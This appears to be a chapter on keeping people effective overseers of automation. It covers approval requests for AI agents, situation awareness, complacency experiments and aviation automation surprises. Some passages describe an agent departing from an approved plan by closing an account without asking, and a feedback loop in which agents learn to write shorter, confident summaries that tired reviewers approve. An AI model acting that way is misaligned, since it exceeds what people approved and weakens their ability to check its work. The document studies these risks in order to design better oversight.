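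Several developers then judged the finished work by the plan, as if it accurately recorded what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what the agent did in between. But another had watched an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later, and make a different one elsewhere in the project. Someone who had read only the plan would have missed this inconsistency, because the design in the plan was consistent.

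Some developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some trusted the agent most in programming languages they didn't know, where they were least able to check its work. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks. Skipping monitoring is riskier with the longer tasks people now give agents, because the work has more time to drift from the plan.

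A language model can depart from a plan that a person has approved, just as it can depart from written instructions, so separate software has to compare the model's actions with what the person approved.

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to move the firm's paper orders to a cheaper supplier, and the buyer approves. Halfway through, the agent discovers that the old supplier holds a deposit. It closes the account to get the deposit back, which also cancels a delivery of ink that the firm needs. If the software turned the approved plan into a list of permitted actions, closing an account would not be on it, and the agent would have to ask first. The buyer could then answer that one question without rereading the whole plan.

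For a long job, it is probably best for a person to approve the plan and any step that is irreversible or departs from it, while an automatic check handles the routine steps. None of these experiments has tested the full combination.

### What a good request looks like

Software should make few approval requests, so that the reviewer has time to consider each one. A buyer with ten minutes a day for approvals can spend three seconds on each of 200 requests or two minutes on each of five. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend leaving anything that doesn't need judgement to automatic checks, and grouping related actions for the reviewer to consider together. For example, forty routine stock orders could become one list. The software should then put any unusual order at the top, or the reviewer will be as likely to miss it as in a stream of single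 requests.

The answer also has to be able to change something important. The agent should ask after it has chosen an action but before it does anything that can't be undone. If the buyer uses the same button in the same window to approve opening a spreadsheet and making a £20,000 payment, they will learn to press it without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest making reviewers think a little at such moments, for instance by having them record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. They argue for this but don't test it in an experiment, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

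An approval request should describe the effects of an action, including any that the person might not expect. "Permanently delete 214 invoices, including 12 that are unpaid?" is better than "Run the clean-up script?", which leaves out the effects. The tactical director's order to ready the launchers would have been much harder to give by mistake if his screen had displayed a warning that the units were in automatic mode and would fire. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had the most trouble with actions that went beyond what they expected, so a request should most prominently show anything the person didn't ask for.

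The reviewer needs some information that the agent didn't write. An agent's summary repeats the agent's mistakes, so a reviewer who reads only the summary can check little more than whether it sounds sensible. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a regular supplier but with a new bank account. The agent correctly reports that the payment details match the invoice. If the payment software adds from its own records that the firm has paid this supplier 36 times but never to this account, the reviewer has a reason to phone the supplier before approving.

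## Keeping the operator aware while the machine does the work

A buyer can decide on a good approval request from what is on the screen, but an operator who has to step in without a request must already know what the machine is doing. Keeping track of that is hard when the machine nearly always works correctly.

### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For example, drone B has photographed two of its three sections at the flooded bridge. At the first level, the operator sees that the battery is at 42% and that gusts have raised its use to 5% a minute. At the second, the operator works out that the drone needs 30% to get home in this wind with its reserve intact, which leaves 12%, or about two and a half minutes of flying.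 At the third, the operator predicts that the drone can't finish the last section on this flight, because that section takes four minutes.

An operator can fail at any of these levels. One may never look at the battery. Another may see 42% and think it is plenty because it is nearly half. A third may understand that the margin is small but not think ahead to the next section.

In INSPECT BRIDGE, the planning software does this arithmetic and prompts the operator about a second flight. The operator's awareness matters when the software is wrong, for example because a faulty gauge reads 42% when the battery is nearly empty. An operator who has followed the flight might notice that the drone has been flying against the wind for ten minutes and that the reading looks too high.

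### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why operators lose this awareness. It mainly covers process plants, where operators control temperatures, pressures and flows. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that are too hard to automate, and must also watch the automatic control and take over if it fails.

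Operators need manual skill to take over from the machine, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so they need more skill than usual.

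Operators also need to know how the plant behaves, and they learn this by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned their skills under manual control. Later generations of operators would not have that experience.

Even an expert needs time to catch up with the current state of the plant. An operator in manual control keeps in mind predictions and decisions about the process, which are more useful than the raw readings. These take time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who has to react to a sudden failure has no time to prepare in this way.

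The operator could instead just watch, and call an expert if something looks wrong. Bainbridge objected that people are bad at watching. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

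If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge says the operator has been given "an impossible task".

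Automation can also hide the evidence of a fault by compensating for it. A drone that leans harder into a rising wind keeps its camera steady, so the operator sees sharp pictures until the motors reach their limit. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor for unusual corrections as well as unusual results. Tan and colleagues describe a similar problem with automation that gradually becomes less reliable without warning. Operators have to infer the decline from occasional errors while carrying on with the task.

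Bainbridge built her case from other people's studies and from reasoning about plants. Over the next decade, researchers tested parts of it directly.

### Experiments on passive watching and complacency

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

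Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of operators' reduced awareness was the change from active to passive processing. An operator who chooses a route has to compare it with the alternatives and so learns something about each, but one who watches a program choose can skip the comparison, even while looking at the screen.

Operators may also check a machine less than they should because they assume it is working, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. In the main task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the automation monitored the gauges and corrected faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. For some, the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between low and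 high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes such an experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The automation caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. After about 40 minutes, people whose automation alternated between the two levels were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low in the group whose automation had constant reliability. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

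People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better than those whose automation missed two, so the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation. The researchers hypothesized that people form an early opinion of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop revising it.

Competing work was also necessary for the effect. When the 1993 participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. Both groups received those instructions, so they can't explain the difference between the groups. But the instructions do resemble real working conditions, where an organisation automates a task so that people can do other work.

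*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passive watching is the problem, operators of more automated systems should cope worse when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

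For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation. It is +1 if every step up in automation raised the measure, −1 if every step lowered it, and 0 if there was no consistent direction. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
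| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually helped with routine work but also hurt performance after a failure, though less consistently. These results show how often the effects appeared, not how large they were. An experiment in which operators took two seconds longer could count as much as one in which they lost control.

The trade-off looked much stronger when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 correlation is weak evidence on its own. It fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, though, because choosing is the part of the task that makes people think.

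Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They found little sign of the trade-off in those four, and they doubt that results from students with a few hours' training apply to a professional control room.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had better data on professionals. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed four studies conducted in nuclear plant simulators. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped with failures. The researchers searched performance records, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost track, and found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

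In another of the four, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures.

The main dispute concerns a study of licensed crews, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). The crews worked in a full-scale simulator with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. When a valve in the pressure-relief system failed to close, crews with more automation did not respond detectably worse, and they scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

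Wickens and colleagues' most serious objection is that the valve failed while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps crews manage plant faults ought to help when one occurs. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad advice. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 summary supports this objection, because it lists the crews' performance under routine work and has no entry for performance after an automation failure.

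The awareness test is also open to question because it measured whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing that the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the test, arguing that it picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment.

Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews may be too few to detect a real difference, and that the study did not measure routine performance for comparison. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack model predicts.

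These objections mean the nuclear study doesn't refute the trade-off, but they don't make the student experiments any more realistic. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to complex workplaces. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that earlier findings on partly automated driving were also mixed, though some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often. A designer should expect some loss of readiness when software chooses the actions, and should measure it with the people who will do the job.

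### People who supervise AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now design oversight of AI agents wears down the people who do it. Judging an agent's work takes expertise and an understanding of what the agent has done so far. People who leave the work to the agent get less practice at both. They also have to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than anyone can read them.

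This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues took no new measurements. The evidence for the parts of their argument varies a lot.

The most direct evidence is for a decline in attention during a session, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests than they did early on. The decline could come from tiredness or habit, and might disappear after a night's sleep. The evidence that people take shortcuts comes mostly from interviews, such as those with developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

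The claim that people lose skills permanently is harder to support. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts of tedious work and fading engagement, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay differs from reviewing an agent's actions, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show that they lost an ability.

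Mitchell and colleagues also infer a potential feedback loop. Suppose the purchasing firm's buyer is tired and approves requests faster when the agent's summaries are short and confident. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains the next version on them, that version will write shorter, more confident summaries, and the buyer will read even less. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate the whole loop in a deployed agent. The developer could weaken the loop by checking approvals against what happened later, such as whether an approved payment turned out to be fraudulent.

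One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which gives the objection some support, though interruption rates don't measure how many mistakes users miss.

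Researchers could test whether supervising agents causes lasting skill loss by randomly assigning some developers to do part of their work without an agent for several months, then having all the developers review code that contains planted mistakes. Without such a comparison, the case for lasting skill loss rests largely on analogy with other kinds of automation.

### Keeping some of the decisions

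Automating less of the decision is the remedy with the most experimental support. In the flight experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task this way than under full automation.

Intermediate automation doesn't always help, though. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied intermediate automation as a way to keep people involved in a control task. With that experiment included, the meta-analysis showed almost no relation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure, and awareness tended to rise with automation. The meta-analysis also found no middle level that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

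A reasonable compromise is to let software gather and analyse information, but leave the choice to a person when a failure would be serious and there is time to choose. At the bridge, the planner could forecast each drone's battery while the operator picks the next section. This would slow the job, and the operator could become a bottleneck with more drones.

### Manual practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Fifteen minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour shift. If that is too risky or disruptive, she thought the organisation must provide simulator practice.

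Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues also tested short switches between manual and automatic control. Participants worked for ten minutes by hand, ten with one task automated, and ten by hand again, and repeated this four times. The researchers detected no drop in performance when participants returned to manual control. This suggests that brief handovers are harmless, but ten minutes is far too short for skills to fade, so the experiment can't show how much practice an operator needs to preserve them.

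Ordinary manual work won't prepare operators for a rare emergency, but a simulator can if engineers know how the plant would behave. For faults that nobody has foreseen, Bainbridge thought operators should practise general problem-solving strategies. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators learn so little on the job. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) warn in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that training, procedures and design can add to the problem they are supposed to solve.

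### Rotation and planted errors

People can stay vigilant for only half an hour, so it may help to have operators take turns watching. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and enforced breaks for people who oversee agents, but they don't test either.

Rotation is harder to arrange when operators need time to understand the process before they take over. If each operator watches for 30 minutes and needs 15 minutes beforehand to catch up, every half-hour of watching takes 45 minutes of staff time. With 30 minutes to catch up, it takes an hour. Two-hour watches would cut the extra time to between an eighth and a quarter of the watch, but would exceed the limit if little is happening on the display. Rotation therefore works best where the incoming operator can understand the situation quickly.

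Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to counter complacency, because operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output instead, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. The software must then remove any planted error that a reviewer approves, or the exercise could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

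### Summaries and predictions

A good handover summary can help an incoming operator catch up faster. For example, "Drone B has one section left and can't finish it on this battery, so expect a request for a second flight" covers all three levels of awareness, while the operator would learn very little from "All drones normal". The value of such a summary follows from Bainbridge's point that operators work from predictions and decisions more than raw readings, but she didn't compare different summaries.

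In *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System*, Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues (2002) proposed something similar for a person directing up to 30 uncrewed combat aircraft, but did not test their design. The operator would see a preview of the automation's planned actions, and could set an alert for an aircraft that was low on fuel and hadn't reached its objective. The software would also list relevant information it had not taken into account, so the operator could supply it.

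According to NASA teaching slides, transparency can reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. Bainbridge suspected that a display could be too easy to read. People remember information better when they have had to think about it, so an operator who takes in every answer at a glance may learn little about the plant.

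Prompts to predict what comes next would make the operator do some of that thinking. Before drone B starts its second section, the operator could be prompted to predict its battery level at the end, and the screen could then show the guess beside the actual figure. Whitlow and colleagues wanted operators to schedule future decision points while planning a mission, partly to prepare them for those decisions. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar questions for people reviewing agents. The idea fits the evidence on active processing, but neither group tested whether it helps anyone take over. A prompt takes attention away from the task, so prompts should appear during quiet periods and not while the operator is dealing with a fault.

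## Automation surprise and how to design against it

Researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something the operator didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. This often happens when nothing has broken. At the flooded bridge, for example, drone C keeps flying home after its link comes back, because the play makes it wait for an order before it returns to work. An operator who had forgotten that rule might think the drone was faulty.

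Most of the evidence comes from airliners. In 1989 Earl Wiener reported that pilots in computerised cockpits most often asked three questions: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) add other questions from pilots, such as "How did I get into this mode?"

In *When the airplane is more technically advanced than you*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes flying a small plane when a controller cleared him to climb. The plane stayed at 2,500 feet while he looked for the right autopilot setting. He could have pulled back on the controls, but he was afraid of losing the route he had programmed before takeoff. He thinks many pilots make the same mistake of trying to solve a problem with the automation by using more automation.

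### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting of the automation that determines what a given input or event does. With caps lock on, for example, the "a" key types "A". A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 made a mode error, because the system was in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire.

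A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). The researchers found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

Unlike a word processor, which changes mode only when somebody presses a key, an autopilot also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or its speed becomes unsafe. Pilots can therefore end up in the wrong mode without touching anything.

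### What pilots reported, and what they knew

The flight management system is a computer that stores a plane's route and can fly it automatically. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when the system had surprised them. The 135 who replied sent in 28 reports of mode changes they hadn't ordered and 38 about how the system planned climbs and descents.

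In one report, controllers had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew didn't update the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have begun its descent, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew got it to descend, the computer made it drop at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum limit.

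Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with an incident to report were probably more likely to do so. The survey therefore provides good examples but does not reliably show how common such incidents are.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Nearly all could handle routine tasks, but many had trouble with unusual ones.

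Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle (the part of the automation that controls engine power) pushes the engines towards takeoff power. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

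Later, the pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly told them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none.

The simulator also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display.

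Pilots answered a question about the aborted takeoff instead of performing one, so the result may overstate the danger. A pilot who felt the levers move might hold them back, as two participants said they would. But the study also revealed gaps in pilots' knowledge that they couldn't have reported in a survey. "I never knew that I did not know this," one commented afterwards.

Researchers later studied the Airbus A320, whose automation was more autonomous, and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred in full flight simulations. The newer design seemed to create more situations in which pilots intervened late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more without their input and its parts were more closely linked.

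Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate order, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. They found that crews usually notice a problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays. A crew that notices a missed level-off only when the aircraft flies through the altitude has already lost most of the time it had to prevent the error.

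### Air Inter 148

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg at night hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had 162 hours of flying time on the A320 and the copilot had 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

The approach called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot panel used the same window for two descent modes. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* explains that entering "−3.3" would command that angle in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in the other.

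The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the normal rate. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, it hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, at a point where it should have been at 4,300 feet.

The French Commission of Investigation kept several theories, including an unintended command by a crew who misunderstood the autopilot's mode, though many accounts treat the wrong mode as the established cause. Adenot and Nehme, in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, describe two possible errors. The captain may have entered the number he intended, 3.3, but forgotten to switch from the descent-rate mode to the angle mode. Or he may have meant to use the descent-rate mode and dialled the wrong number out of habit, because he had just used 3.3 in his briefing.

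One change to the display could expose either mistake. The Commission of Investigation recommended showing the target on the primary flight display, where pilots had learned to check the result of an order. It also wanted the panel to show the target unambiguously in ordinary units. A pilot who expects a gentle descent is much more likely to notice "−3,300 feet per minute" than "−33".

### Surprises that don't begin with a wrong entry

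Before an A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot had put it into "open descent" mode, apparently without knowing it. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores altitude limits in the flight plan. A pilot could select the mode directly, but selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off also activated it. Sarter and Woods think the pilot didn't realise that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target altitude and had begun to level off. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

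A sensor fault can cause a surprise even when the crew has made no mistake with the modes. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was almost 2,000 feet up on its approach to Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter read −8 feet. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it would for touchdown. The aircraft slowed, stalled and crashed, killing nine people. A false sensor reading also triggered the automatic nose-down commands in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

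Asiana Flight 214 shows how a mode change can contribute to an accident when the operator has an incomplete mental model, or picture of how the machine works. The Boeing 777 hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, and three passengers died. According to the aviation site Avi-Go, the crew had expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board worked out why the 777's autothrottle hadn't kept the aircraft from slowing too much. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode for changing altitude. The altitude setting was 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it left the levers where they were. The autothrottle could normally activate itself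 and add power if the aircraft became too slow, but not in this mode. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target.

The board mainly blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also blamed the complexity of the automation, and said that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described it inadequately.

### How well pilots understand their automation

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 178 airline pilots written descriptions of surprises and asked what could have caused them. Every pilot considered the takeoff case, and half considered each of the other cases.

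| Surprise | Pilots who gave only sound explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft overshoots the radio beam leading to the runway | 83% |
| The pilot enters a lower altitude during a level-off, and the aircraft keeps climbing | 49% |
| The aircraft won't turn straight after takeoff | 48% |
| The pilot enters a new runway, and the aircraft doesn't join the approach to it | 29% |
| The aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

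Pilots did best on the overshoot, which could just as easily happen when flying by hand, and worst on the two surprises that depended on calculations hidden inside the flight computer. Flight experience didn't predict who would do well, so pilots don't seem to fill these gaps in their knowledge just by flying more.

The results may understate what pilots know about their own aircraft, because some events might not apply to the type they flew. Mauro and colleagues also counted missing answers as wrong.

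### The cancelled level-off as a state diagram

A level-off can also fail when the pilot changes only the rate of climb. Everett Palmer of NASA described such a case in 1995, from a simulator study of 22 airline crews. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) use it in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* to show how a designer can find an automation surprise by analyzing the design.

Controllers had told the crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which "armed" the autopilot to level off there. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second later, the captain raised the climb rate to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft flew through 5,000 feet, and he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

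In fact, it had armed. But once the autopilot began levelling off, it treated a new climb rate as an order to leave that mode, and it no longer had an altitude limit to return to. These simplified diagrams show the difference between what a pilot might reasonably believe and what the autopilot does:

```
A pilot's model

  NO LIMIT --set 5,000 ft--> LIMIT SET --reach 5,000 ft--> HOLDING

  (A new climb rate doesn't remove the limit.)

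The autopilot

  NO LIMIT --set 5,000 ft--> ARMED --get close--> LEVELLING OFF --reach 5,000 ft--> HOLDING
     ^                                                  |
     +----------------- new climb rate -----------------+
```

The pilot's model has fewer states, but that alone isn't a problem. A pilot doesn't need to think about "armed" and "levelling off" separately if the aircraft stops at 5,000 feet in both cases. To compare the diagrams, the designer treats both of those states as matching "limit set", then follows the same events through each diagram:

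| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet | Limit set | Armed | Yes |
| Aircraft gets close | Limit set | Levelling off | Yes |
| Captain changes the climb rate | Limit set | No limit | No |

The mismatch appears as soon as the captain changes the climb rate, well before the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet. The only sign in the cockpit that the limit was vulnerable was a small display window that had gone blank. The captain can't have been reacting to the blank window, because nobody can read a display and turn a wheel in a tenth of a second. But a clearer display might have alerted him during the next ten seconds or more.

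### Automating the comparison

Two small diagrams are easy to check by hand, but a real autopilot has far too many states for that. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a simplified description of a system and reports any that break a stated rule. The rule was that the pilot's model must have a limit exactly when the autopilot is armed or levelling off. The program found the cancelled level-off in 0.24 seconds.

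Rushby then tested a repair that other researchers had proposed after analysing the case by hand. The repair kept the limit armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. This solved the original problem, but the program revealed a new one. If the pilot pressed the altitude-hold button partway through the climb, the autopilot now erased the limit, while the pilot's model still included it.

Rushby corrected that and ran the program again. This time it found that a pilot who pressed the altitude button during the level-off, meaning to cancel the limit, would see the aircraft level off anyway. He made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the program found no more mismatches.

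He also added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether there is a limit. With a light that shows when the limit is armed, and a pilot who checks it before every action, no action led to a surprise. This shows that the light contains enough information, but the pilots who took minutes to notice missing symbols are a reason to doubt that real pilots would look at it.

If the test finds no mismatch, that shows only that the machine fits the mental model tested. Rushby didn't know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and he notes that the method can't detect problems with attention or with recalling the right model. He therefore recommends using it alongside trials with pilots. It can cover every sequence in the description, while pilots in a simulator can try only a few.

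Others have extended the approach. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) applies it to a flight guidance system as part of a NASA programme. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulated pilots and aircraft to find problems early in the design.

### How often surprises happen

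De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and found that they experienced about three automation surprises a year each. The typical pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong height or speed. One of the 180 events pilots described damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimate that each pilot has a reportable surprise every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

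The pilots volunteered and relied on memory, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Based on the survey's figures, nearly all surprises end harmlessly, but an airline with 1,000 such pilots would still have several hundred reportable experiences a year. Some events would be counted twice because both pilots remember them.

### Too little monitoring, or ordinary sense-making?

One explanation of these events is that operators are complacent and trust the machine too much to check it properly. Another is that operators always fit what they see to their current understanding of the situation. They can overlook small mismatches until one is too big to ignore, and then they have to form a new understanding. On this view, surprise is a normal part of making sense of a complicated machine that gives poor feedback.

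In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the Dutch survey to compare the two. They expected that if complacency were the main cause, a surprise would sharply reduce trust, an alarm or a colleague would usually reveal the problem, and pilots would blame too much trust or poor situation awareness.

In De Boer and Dekker's survey, 59% of pilots trusted the automation as much after their latest surprise as before, and only 9% reported a large drop in trust. In 89% of cases, the pilot had noticed the problem without help. Pilots most often cited a system malfunction as the cause (63%), but De Boer and Dekker think most of these cases were misunderstandings, since aircraft systems rarely fail.

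That evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilots can't report being surprised by something they never noticed the automation do, so the survey leaves out the cases that complacency would best explain. The reinterpretation of "malfunction" is also a guess, because nobody examined the systems involved.

De Boer and Dekker report that too much trust accounted for 12% of the reasons pilots gave. But pilots could give several reasons for an event, and 38 of the 180 events, or 21%, involved too much trust. The 19% they report for lack of knowledge appears to be a share of events. If so, pilots blamed too much trust and lack of knowledge about equally often.

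The survey is reasonable evidence that misunderstanding plays a large part in everyday surprises, but it can't rule out complacency in the rare serious ones. A single accident can involve both. At San Francisco, the pilot misunderstood the autothrottle, and the crew failed to watch the airspeed.

A company that blames automation surprise only on pilot complacency will tell its pilots to pay more attention and may leave a confusing display unchanged. De Boer and Dekker are right that changing the system deserves more effort, because the same display will confuse the next crew too.

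### Matching the remedy to the cause

Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, argues that no single remedy can work, because surprises that look alike have different causes. The cases above suggest these pairings:

| Cause | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in the right mode | Dialling 3.3 out of habit when setting a descent rate | Show the full value and its unit |
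| Right entry in the wrong mode | Entering an angle while the panel is set for a descent rate | Make the two modes look different |
| Mode change nobody ordered | The autopilot starts to level off, and the next input cancels the limit | Remove the side effect, or announce it |
| Hidden sensor fault | An altimeter gives a height of −8 feet in mid-air | Compare sensors and show any disagreement |
| Incomplete mental model | Expecting the autothrottle to add power in every mode | Remove the exception, or train for it |

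Fewer modes would give pilots less to learn. The 737-300 gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, and they tended to rely on a few familiar ones. Some airlines tell crews not to use certain features, but such a policy can't stop the automation from changing modes by itself. Mauro and colleagues also doubt that automation can become much simpler while it has to handle such varied conditions.

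Designers can also reduce what pilots have to know without removing modes. Rushby suggests judging a design by the simplest mental model that predicts its behaviour. After his repairs, the autopilot still had a separate levelling-off mode, but a pilot could ignore it without being surprised. This is the best remedy where possible, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or attention.

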